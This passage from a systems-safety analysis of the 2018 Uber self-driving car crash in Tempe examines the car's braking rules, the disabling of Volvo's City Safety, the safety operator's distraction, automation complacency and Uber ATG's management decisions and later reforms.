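|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| 7 m/s² at once, but only after the one-second wait | 37 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, within both of ATG's limits | 35 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, up to 7 m/s² with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, 0.92 g at once | None: the car stops about 5 feet short |

Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. The 5-foot margin in the last row is too small to rely on, because the car would have covered it in less than a tenth of a second, and real brakes take time to build up force. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the impact speed would have been about 14 mph.

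The estimates don't account for the extra time that braking would have given Herzberg to cross. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached her path more than 0.4 seconds later, and at her walking pace she would have been over two feet further along. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was walking towards, so two feet might have taken her at least partly out of the car's way.

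ATG's limit on jerk made more difference than its limit on deceleration. A car obeying both would have reached Herzberg 1.23 seconds after it started to brake, when its deceleration would have been only 6.2 m/s². That is below the 7 m/s² ceiling, so raising the ceiling alone would have changed nothing. The estimated impact speed of 35 mph is somewhat high, because the car was already slowing gently for its turn. If the braking had added to that deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

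The calculation also shows how the rules reinforced each other. If ATG had removed only the one-second wait, the ADS would have run its test 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping within the remaining 73 feet would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above the limit, so the ADS would have sounded the alert a second earlier but still not braked hard. If ATG had instead removed only the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, hard braking would have begun about 12 feet before impact. With both rules removed, the jerk limit would still have kept the impact speed at 30 to 35 mph.

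### Why City Safety was off

The car's version of City Safety could detect vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. It was active whenever a person was driving, but it switched off along with Volvo's other driver-assistance systems when the operator engaged the ADS. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on.

If City Safety had stayed on, two automatic controllers would have been acting on the same brakes. Leveson and Thomas write that this structure is attractive because each controller can act quickly without waiting for the other, but difficult because each may depend on assumptions about what the other will do. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) diagrams the ways unsafe control can arise, including conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication between controllers.

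ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for regarding their systems as incompatible. First, the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so one system was highly likely to misinterpret the other's signals. In STAMP's terms, each controller could have corrupted the other's feedback. Second, Volvo had not designed the car's brake module to assign priority if City Safety and the ADS both sent it braking commands. City Safety could have commanded an emergency stop while the ADS commanded light braking, with no rule for which command the brakes should follow.

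These are serious engineering reasons, and running both systems without solving either problem could have created new hazards. But ATG and Volvo resolved the conflict by disabling City Safety, which left only the ADS, and the ADS could do less. City Safety would warn a driver of an impending collision and brake even if it could only soften the impact. The ADS waited one second before warning the operator, and it braked hard only if that could prevent the crash. The NTSB observed that in some respects the ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety.

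Volvo took part in this decision. According to the NTSB's factual report on the car's automation, Volvo gave ATG access to its driver-assistance systems so that they would switch off seamlessly when the ADS engaged. Accounts of the crash usually attribute disabling the brakes to Uber alone. The NTSB did not name Volvo among the contributing factors or address any recommendations to it.

A CAST investigator would want to know what Volvo understood about ATG's software, because switching off a backup is easier to justify if the main system will brake hard in an emergency. The NTSB's account does not show whether anyone at Volvo knew about action suppression, or whether anyone at ATG assessed the decisions to switch off City Safety and to withhold braking for one second together. Each decision made the other more dangerous, because the delay mattered more without City Safety, and the car needed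 City Safety more when the ADS did not brake promptly and hard.

### What City Safety might have done

Volvo simulated how its systems would have responded in the crash. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video from the forward-facing cameras. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated car had the real car's known position and speed, and nobody in it reacted.

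The simulated system identified the pedestrian as on a collision path at 50 metres (164 feet), when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. The warning would have come 2.3 seconds before the ADS's alert, and the braking 0.2 seconds before the ADS registered an emergency. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path before it reached her. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

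These results are probably the best case for City Safety. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is generous for a camera at night. Herzberg becomes visible in the recordings from the car's forward cameras only about half a second after the simulated system would have identified her. But the recordings make the road look darker than it was, and they do not show what Volvo's own camera would have detected.

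The simulated performance also exceeds the capabilities the NTSB lists for City Safety. The system's pedestrian and bicyclist function worked at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at roughly 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a bicyclist, but slowing to below 10 mph required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference. The result is physically plausible, since an average deceleration of about 7 m/s² over the remaining distance would have slowed the car enough.

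The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Two outside tests support this conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the crash car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and that car avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 mph.

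### Changes to both systems

After the crash, an internal audit at ATG recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. When ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, City Safety's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while the ADS was driving. ATG had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority in different circumstances. Within nine months of the crash, the two companies had therefore solved both problems they had given as reasons for switching City Safety off. This shows that the conflict was not inherent in having two systems, though the solution may not have seemed easy or urgent before the crash.

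ATG also changed the emergency rules. It first shortened action suppression to less than a second while testing the effect, and then removed it. The ADS now braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. ATG also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the estimates above, these changes together would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe from 39 to about 23 mph, even if the ADS had recognised the danger no sooner.

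ATG reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms or hard braking in response to them. This is encouraging because false alarms were the reason for the delay, but ATG had restricted its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum of 25 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about 35 feet under the new limits, so the ADS has much more time to determine whether a hazard is real. ATG had also made other software changes, including to path prediction, and these may have reduced false alarms too.

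The NTSB criticised both of the original decisions. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system, but formally found that the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. In Tempe, the delay from suppressing the manoeuvre deserves at least as much attention, because by the time it ended, hard braking could have reduced the impact speed by only about 2 mph. The NTSB also found that ATG had removed a layer of protection when it turned off City Safety without replacing its full capabilities, and that turning the system back on had restored one.

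## The operator as the last line of defence

With City Safety off and the ADS suppressing its own braking, only the operator could still have stopped the car. She had to see the woman crossing the road and brake, whether or not the software's prediction was correct. To explain why she did not do so in time, an analyst using CAST asks what the job demanded, what the operator could see and hear, what she believed about the car, and why looking away seemed acceptable to her.

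### What the job required

ATG's procedures gave the person in the driver's seat these tasks while the ADS was driving:

- Watch the road and the behaviour of the ADS.
- Hover with both hands above the steering wheel and one foot above the brake pedal.
- Record ("tag") unusual events on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard.
- Take control in an emergency.

Operators tagged three kinds of event: something of interest outside the car, such as a stopped school bus; an odd action by the ADS; and a fault in the onboard equipment. Tagging an event took one or two touches while the car was moving. After an operator took over, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, and she was to press one if she could.

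These tasks competed for her visual attention. The NTSB points out that an operator had to look away from the road, if only occasionally, to use the tablet. Hovering over the controls shortens the time an operator needs to reach them, but not the time she needs to notice a hazard.

The operator's instructions on when to take over were also hard to reconcile. The NTSB's factual report on ATG's operations lists the vehicle running a red light, straying into another lane or making any unsafe manoeuvre as reasons to intervene. In emergencies, however, ATG's rule required her to wait until a collision was truly imminent.

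The rule on phones was clearer. ATG banned hand-held phones while driving a test vehicle and treated any physical use of one as grounds for dismissal. It allowed a mounted, hands-free device for official purposes such as navigation. Trainers reviewed the policy with the operator, she signed a general agreement to follow company rules, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban.

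### Where she was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive began, the inward-facing camera recorded the operator taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and NTSB investigators found that she spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards that spot. Tempe police similarly found that her eyes were off the road for 7 of the last 22 minutes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Driver May Have Been Watching TV Before Fatal Collision* (2018).

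The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. It came on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At the 45 mph limit, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time.

In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after impact. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, her failure to brake before impact counts as an action not taken when safety required it, and her steering, 0.02 seconds before impact, as one taken too late.

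Hulu's records show that the operator's account streamed the talent show *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

### Two accounts of the phones

The operator told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data do not support the last claim, since the tablet showed no alert at the time and recorded no touch from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. She could have been reading it without touching it, but according to the NTSB she was looking lower, at the bottom of the console.

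Her lawyers later gave a different account when they asked an Arizona court to send her criminal case back to the grand jury. Kratter and Morrison, in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, say she was only listening to the show through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. They say the phone by her knee was her work phone, and she was checking it for messages on Slack, which ATG used to communicate with operators on the road. According to the motion, ATG required operators to follow these messages throughout a shift and reprimanded those who were slow to answer.

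The best evidence for this account is that the two phones looked different. The work phone had a black case and the personal phone a metallic gold one. The lawyers say the video shows her putting down the black phone before the drive and picking up the gold one, apparently from the passenger seat, after the crash. Police had found the Hulu application on the gold phone. The evidence about Slack is weaker. The lawyers point to no record that any message arrived, because they believe the software police used to extract the phones' data could not detect Slack messages. Their account also contradicts what she said in her own interview about where the two phones were, and the NTSB's probable cause refers to her personal phone.

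The NTSB's operations report gives the Slack explanation some indirect support. When ATG's cars carried two people, the co-pilot communicated with the base. After ATG switched to a single operator, that task presumably passed to her, though the report does not confirm this.

The dispute matters to a CAST investigator because the two accounts call for different remedies. If the operator was watching television, ATG failed to enforce a sound rule, but if she was reading work messages, ATG had assigned her a task that took her eyes off the road. Slack's message logs and ATG's written instructions to solo operators could help establish which she was doing. Under either account, looking away for 26.5 seconds was incompatible with her duty to watch the road.

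### What she could know about the car

The tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement along it. The NTSB's description mentions no display of objects the ADS had detected. In the earlier two-person crews, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat called out a cyclist or a stop sign, and the other checked a laptop and said whether the system had detected it. An operator working alone had no such check. The ADS was equally silent when the road was empty, when it was tracking a pedestrian and predicting her path wrongly, and when it had recognised an emergency and was withholding the brakes.

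The ADS's only warning of the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact. It had alerted the operator once before on that trip, more than 19 minutes earlier, that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event and soon switched the ADS back on, so an alert could bring her back to the task. She might have reacted faster to an urgent alarm, but a warning at the start of action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably still have come too late for her to stop. The car had no system to warn her when she looked away for too long, and ATG added a camera for this after the crash.

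Her beliefs about the brakes are harder to establish. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, write in her defence that she did not know City Safety was off or how the ADS would behave in an emergency. They add that, given what Uber told its operators about the car's safety systems, she had every reason to think checking Slack was safe. The NTSB found that she was knowledgeable about the ADS and ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. Its account of her training mentions the system's limitations in general but does not specify whether instructors explained the braking delay or told her that City Safety was off.

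If the operator did not know that engaging the ADS switched off City Safety, her process model included a backup that was not there. Looking away, though still against her instructions, would then have seemed less dangerous than it was. The mistake would have been easy to make, because operators still had City Safety whenever they drove the car themselves.

### What 73 runs had taught her

By the night of the crash, the operator had spent 152 hours supervising the ADS. Her lawyers say that all 73 of her runs on the Tempe loop passed without incident and that she never encountered a jaywalker there. She had told the NTSB that she routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing. Both statements could be true, since the loop accounted for only 18 percent of her driving hours. The NTSB does not report how often she had to take over from the ADS on the loop.

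Even a perfect record over 73 runs would have been weak evidence of safety. Suppose that the ADS fails dangerously on a fraction *p* of runs, each independent of the others. The chance of 73 runs without such a failure is

(1 − p)⁷³,

which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 0.04. Her experience could not have ruled out, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, a dangerous failure once in every 25 runs. Few people would draw that conclusion after months of watching a car drive itself competently. She had also received a bonus for her performance in late 2017 and had never had a reprimand, and her supervisor had not reported watching any video of her at work. If she had looked away on earlier runs, nothing had happened to suggest that it was a problem.

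Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the resulting decline in monitoring. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial control tasks, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so making automation more reliable can make its human supervisor worse at monitoring it. The NTSB had identified driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes, in Williston, Florida, and Culver City, California. Both involved cars that could steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead but needed a driver's constant attention.

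Google had encountered this problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in its prototype self-driving cars. Wired reports that Google told them to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to develop cars that needed no human supervisor.

Operators at ATG told Wired that concentrating had been easier when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. On his first day alone in a car, Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph with his phone at a red light and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. The case suggests that even a conscientious operator may be unaware of some of his own lapses in attention. Asking operators to monitor themselves or report their own lapses therefore offers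 limited protection.

Complacency explains the Tempe evidence less well than it explains Caplinger's lapse. The operator had put the phone in place before she left the garage, and the show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot explain the distraction. The NTSB calls the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction and calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true if her trust in the car had grown over the previous months and made a phone on the console seem harmless. Recordings from her earlier shifts could have tested this by showing whether her looks away grew longer over time, but the NTSB's published analysis of her gaze covers only the last trip.

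Green, in *Death By Uber 3*, describes the loss of vigilance as inevitable when people passively monitor a highly reliable system. In a later part of the same series, Green objects that the word "complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. The objection has some merit, because the word suggests smugness, whereas the research describes a predictable response to a certain kind of work. But "inevitable" goes too far for Tempe. A gradual loss of vigilance may be unavoidable over a long shift, but the operator chose to start a television show.

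### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that any driver would have found the collision hard to avoid. That impression came from the car's video, which is misleading. Phoenix New Times filmed the site at the same time of night about a week later and recorded more light on the road than Uber's video showed. A forensic firm, Wolf Technical Services, could find no explanation for how underexposed Uber's video was. NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour also found visibility considerably better than in the recording.

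Four nights after the crash, police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian there. An officer of about Herzberg's height stood near the median in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while another drove the crash car towards the site. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet, nearly ten seconds away at the speed of the crash. The officer was easier to spot than Herzberg would have been, because the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

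The NTSB did not rely on that distance. Its investigators established that nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg after the first radar detection, but the car was then still in a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. They therefore also considered a driver who could first be expected to notice her when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. They estimated that this driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

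This estimate appears to be too strict. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds before impact, and Kratter and Morrison use the same subtraction to argue that the driver had only 1.8 seconds. But a car covers much less distance in 2.1 seconds of braking than it would at constant speed. At the 0.92 g of deceleration that police measured, a car travelling at 44.8 mph stops in about 73 feet. The driver could therefore have travelled another 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, before braking. The table applies the same calculation to slower and faster reactions, assuming that the brakes reach full force at once.

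| Time from the end of the curve to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Stops about 70 feet short |
| 2.0 seconds | Stops about 40 feet short |
| 2.5 seconds | Stops about 5 feet short |
| 3.0 seconds | Hits her at about 27 mph |

Tempe police calculated that the operator could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road, and called the crash "entirely avoidable". Green argues in *Death By Uber 1* that the police work was badly flawed in its sight distance and reaction time, and that it relied on data from people driving ordinary cars. People who supervise automation respond more slowly. This criticism weakens the police verdict more than the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would *likely* have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Even the three-second response in the table would have taken 12 mph off the recorded impact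 speed of 39 mph.

Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor who saw Herzberg would also have had to judge whether the car was about to slow down by itself. Within ATG's limits the ADS needed roughly 140 feet to stop, so it could have braked in time until about 1.6 seconds after the end of the curve. A person braking fully could have waited until 2.6 seconds. An operator who trusted the ADS until it could no longer stop in time would therefore have had about one second to realise this and brake. This is an inference from the NTSB's figures, and no operator could have known the exact distances, but it shows the danger of instructing operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent. An attentive operator who braked as soon as she was in doubt would probably have saved Herzberg's life, while one who waited for certainty might only have made the impact less severe.

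### Explaining her conduct and judging it

Tracing the operator's inattention to the design of her job does not necessarily excuse her, because conduct can be both predictable and blameworthy. Speeding is common enough that engineers design roads to allow for it, but courts still punish drivers who speed. Kratter and Morrison conclude that the operator is excused, arguing that if distraction is a typical consequence of automation, it cannot be the gross departure from reasonable care that negligent homicide requires.

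A court judging the operator must compare her with a reasonable person in the same seat, with the same training and knowledge of the rules. That comparison depends partly on facts still in dispute, such as which phone she was looking at and what she believed about the brakes. Some of her colleagues judged her harshly. Flavio Beltran, an operator whom ATG had dismissed for taking a photograph with his phone, told Wired that her behaviour was much worse than his own.

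An investigator explains the crash by comparing one arrangement of controls with another. A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night, and a systems account that left this out would be incomplete, but that change would not have made the test programme safe. Even some careful people among the 254 operators ATG employed in Tempe would eventually have looked away at the wrong moment, and the ADS would have given them no more warning than it gave the operator in the crash.

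## How Uber managed the risk of its test programme

ATG's managers could not tell in advance which operator would look away at the wrong moment, but they could expect that someone would. They decided how many people sat in each car, how closely anyone watched the operators, and which risks the software left to them. Three constraints on those decisions follow from the rule that a test car must have a working controller throughout the drive. The wording is an inference:

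- For every known weakness of the ADS, ATG must have another control that works when the ADS does not.
- Operators must stay attentive, and ATG must find out quickly when one does not.
- Nobody may remove or weaken a safeguard before someone has checked what else depends on it.

The NTSB faulted ATG on the first two constraints, concluding that it had not adequately managed the risk from the ADS's limitations or adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency. The third constraint is easiest to test against a change ATG made to its crews five months before the crash.

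### From two operators to one

When the operator joined ATG in June 2017, every car driving itself carried one person behind the wheel and another, the "event tagger", beside them with a laptop. ATG phased out the second position in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles, and that the new dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the same two employees could now log twice as many miles.

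The second operator had other duties besides tagging events. The table lists the duties that the NTSB describes and who performed them after the change, though some of these assignments are inferred.

| What the second operator did | Who or what did it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Recorded unusual events | The remaining operator, on the tablet |
| Followed the car's path on a laptop and called out road signs | Nobody |
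| Noticed hazards that the driver had missed | Nobody |
| Reminded the driver, by being there, to do the job | A camera whose recordings supervisors rarely reviewed |
| Talked to the operations base | Probably the remaining operator |

The job title may help explain the decision. Managers who thought of the second person as a tagger would see no need for one once tagging became easy. The NTSB saw that person as a safeguard who could spot hazards and keep the driver on task.

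The operator in the crash switched to working alone on 25 October, and according to the NTSB's operations report, she last carried a paying passenger that same month. ATG stopped carrying passengers in November to concentrate on development. It had never intended passengers to act as a safeguard, but few operators would stream a television show with a customer or colleague in the car.

Fortune (2018), citing the *New York Times*, reported that some employees objected on safety grounds at the time to the change from two operators to one. One engineer told Business Insider that an operator who also had to tag events was in effect looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. The engineer's estimate was an impression, and it does not fit the crash trip, on which the operator did not touch the tablet for the last 19 minutes. Unless she was reading work messages, as her lawyers say, the extra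 workload mattered less that night than the absence of a second operator.

### Drift towards risk

Leveson holds that organisations under pressure tend to migrate towards higher risk, an idea she takes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Managers can see the resources a safeguard uses but not the accidents it prevents. If they remove it, usually nothing goes wrong for a while, and they take this as evidence that they never needed it. The next decision starts from the reduced level of protection. Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it, particularly if they know only their own part of the system and assume the other safeguards still work.

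ATG was under pressure. Its cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to a *New York Times* story relayed by the Phoenix television station 12 News. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but a gap that large would still worry managers. Business Insider's sources said that ATG's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and wanted his demonstration ride to show progress.

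Saving on wages was probably not Uber's main reason for using one operator per vehicle instead of two. Business Insider put ATG's spending at $600 million a year or more. Assuming, as a guess, that an operator cost $60,000 a year, doubling the 254 operators in Tempe would have cost about $15 million, or 2.5 percent of $600 million. But recruiting and training them would have taken time, which could have slowed the accumulation of test miles, ATG's measure of progress.

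In November 2017, weeks after ATG had halved its crews, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, according to emails that Business Insider saw, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They argued that a sudden manoeuvre was dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. The timing suggests, but does not prove, a link with the goal of a smoother ride, and the engineers' reason is close to the one ATG later gave the NTSB.

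Each of the two changes made the other more dangerous. ATG first removed the person who might have noticed that the driver was distracted, and then left hard braking to the driver. Anyone assessing the second change should have considered how attentive a driver working alone would be. The NTSB found that ATG had no standard procedure that set out who was responsible for assessing risk, so it is unclear who should have done this.

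Drift explains only part of this. It usually implies that nobody notices the growing danger, but ATG's employees objected to using a single operator and managers went ahead anyway. Drift also doesn't account for safeguards that never existed. ATG grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years and put a large fleet on public roads, but by the time of the crash it had never created an operational safety division or a formal safety plan, or appointed a dedicated safety manager.

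### What the earlier incidents revealed

ATG listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two others, passing pedestrians vandalised a stopped test car. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard in a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator struck a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle.

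A manager reading this list would mostly see other people's mistakes, and no pedestrian whom a test car had hit. But the list could not have shown that the cars were safe. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 90 million miles driven. At that rate, the expected number of deaths on the route was

560,000 ÷ 90,000,000 ≈ 0.006.

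Even a fleet 100 times as deadly as ordinary traffic would have had a better than even chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

Operators' interventions were a much richer source of information, because each one could reveal an ADS failure that the operator had caught. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes weekly ATG reports that counted interventions, separated "critical" ones from lesser ones, and recorded "harmful" incidents, meaning those that might have injured someone. ATG therefore had regular feedback about the car, but nothing comparable about how well its operators were watching the road. Using miles between interventions as a measure of success also gave operators a reason not to intervene. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

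The reports that operators did make may have had little effect. One former engineer told Business Insider that drivers felt their feedback "was not changing anything". Another said one team might not know that a second had disabled a feature, or that drivers were reporting poor performance. Neither mentioned jaywalkers, but their accounts make it more plausible that operators kept encountering people in the road and the engineers who wrote the prediction rules did not take this into account.

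### The recordings that supervisors rarely watched

Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, so ATG had a sensor for monitoring operators. ATG told the NTSB that terminal managers spot-checked the recordings at random. But it could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Managers therefore received this feedback mainly when they already suspected a problem, and operators who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report them.

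Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG's video reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Supervisors reviewed video so rarely that this number is a minimum and a poor measure of how common the practice was. These violations should have prompted ATG to review video more often. ATG dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine, although its rule called for dismissal.

Regular checks would have taken little time. Tempe had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators, or about 16 operators each. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken a supervisor less than three hours. On the crash trip, the operator looked down 23 times in under three minutes. If she behaved similarly on other shifts, almost any ten-minute sample would have shown the problem.

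The feedback managers did receive about the operator was favourable. She earned a bonus for late 2017, when she began working alone, but ATG based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether a person is watching the road. Supervisors also held a 10 to 15 minute debriefing after every shift, but an operator was unlikely to volunteer that she had been distracted. In STAMP's terms, the managers' process model included an attentive operator, and nothing they routinely reviewed could have corrected it.

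### The warning of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Miller wrote that the software was dangerous, that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that ATG had not trained its operators properly and kept some who repeatedly made mistakes. The news site The Information published the email in December 2018.

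Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reported Miller's complaint that ATG had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove onto the sidewalk. Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

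Miller's figure for February implies about 14 damaged cars in one month, whereas the list that ATG gave the NTSB averages two incidents a month. The list covers only cars in automated mode, and Miller may have also counted damage that operators caused while driving manually. ATG's repair records could resolve the discrepancy. If they confirmed Miller's figure, they would also show how much damage a manager could miss by looking only at crashes in automated mode.

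The email shows that by 13 March ATG's most senior managers had a written warning about operators and software, and a proposal to restore the safeguard ATG had removed. It does not show that they could have foreseen this crash. Business Insider, describing what may be the same email, concluded that Meyhofer had no chance to act on it in time. Five days is too short to recruit staff, but ATG could have suspended tests or paired its existing operators within days of receiving the email, since it stopped all testing on public roads the day after Herzberg died. ATG had had months to take either step, because objections to single operators dated from the autumn.

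### Was safety culture the cause?

The NTSB defines a safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. Its probable cause lists ATG's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". But the NTSB also cites the missing risk assessment and oversight as the signs that the culture was inadequate. Sumwalt (2019) argues the same way in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, testimony prepared for the US Senate, giving the switching off of City Safety as an example. This explanation is circular if the missing controls are the only evidence of the inadequate culture.

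To avoid this circularity, the explanation has to be tested against other evidence. If ATG's attitude to safety was generally poor, it should also have neglected rules unrelated to the crash, and it did neglect its drug-testing policy. The policy required tests before employment, at random and after accidents, but ATG tested no new employees who started after May 2017, a month before it hired the operator. Her supervisor came to the scene of the crash and did not ask her to take a test. The NTSB found that impairment played no part in the crash, so the missing tests did not cause Herzberg's death, which makes them better evidence about the culture than the unwatched recordings.

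ATG did take some steps to manage risk. It dismissed nine people for using phones, trained its operators for at least three weeks, and had a technical team for system safety. In February 2018 it reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished. ATG seems to have cared enough about safety to write sensible rules, but to have seldom checked whether anyone followed them.

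Some evidence could still refute the cultural explanation, such as a written assessment from autumn 2017 that weighed the loss of the second operator and planned regular video checks to compensate. Records showing that ATG usually acted on employees' warnings would also count against it. ATG's culture would explain little if developers with a strong reputation for safety had also sent out operators alone with cameras that no one monitored. A staff survey leaked to Business Insider after the crash found that employees felt good about the safety of their cars. This measures their confidence, which ATG's managers also had plenty of before the crash, so it does not settle the matter.

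The idea of a safety culture may explain why several controls were missing at once, and it implies that replacing one of them will not be enough. But it gives a manager little guidance on what to do. ATG's guiding values included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", and neither helps anyone decide how many people a test car needs. A more useful finding is that the head of operations also had to act as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for stopping them when they were unsafe.

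### The reforms and the end of ATG

After its internal and external reviews, ATG set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. It also made the operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the ADS. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The internal review also called for clear guidelines on personal devices in both "personal and work-related scenarios", which suggests that the rules on work messages had not been clear enough.

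When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people, whom ATG now called mission specialists. One sat in the driver's seat for at most four hours per shift and only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other did the tagging and served as a second observer. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

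The camera would probably have made a difference in Tempe. The operator's longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash. The chime would have sounded while she was looking away, and a supervisor who read the report promptly would have had time to call her back. Two people can still grow complacent together, and a supervisor can ignore reports, so these controls also need checking.

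Such checking is one purpose of a safety management system. In recommendation H-19-52, the NTSB asked ATG to finish building a system with four parts: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Assurance means continually examining whether existing controls work, which ATG had failed to do with its recordings. The system was still "in its infancy" in May 2019, according to the NTSB's operations report, and ATG expected to need four or five years to complete it.

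Employees disagreed about how deep the changes went. Khosrowshahi told staff at a meeting in late 2018 that "we have screwed up", as Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* recounts, but some insiders doubted that the company had dealt with the underlying problems. In 2020 another manager emailed Khosrowshahi to warn that something had to be said "before a disaster befalls us". Reporting on the email for The Information, Amir Efrati wrote that after about $2.5 billion of investment the car could not go more than half a mile without encountering a problem. The manager mainly complained about the lack of progress, so the email is weak evidence about safety, but it does suggest that at least one manager still felt the need to bypass the unit's leaders.

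Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell ATG to Aurora, a rival developer of self-driving vehicles, and completed the sale the following month. ATG had expected to finish its safety management system in 2024.

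## Road design and public oversight in Tempe, Arizona and Washington

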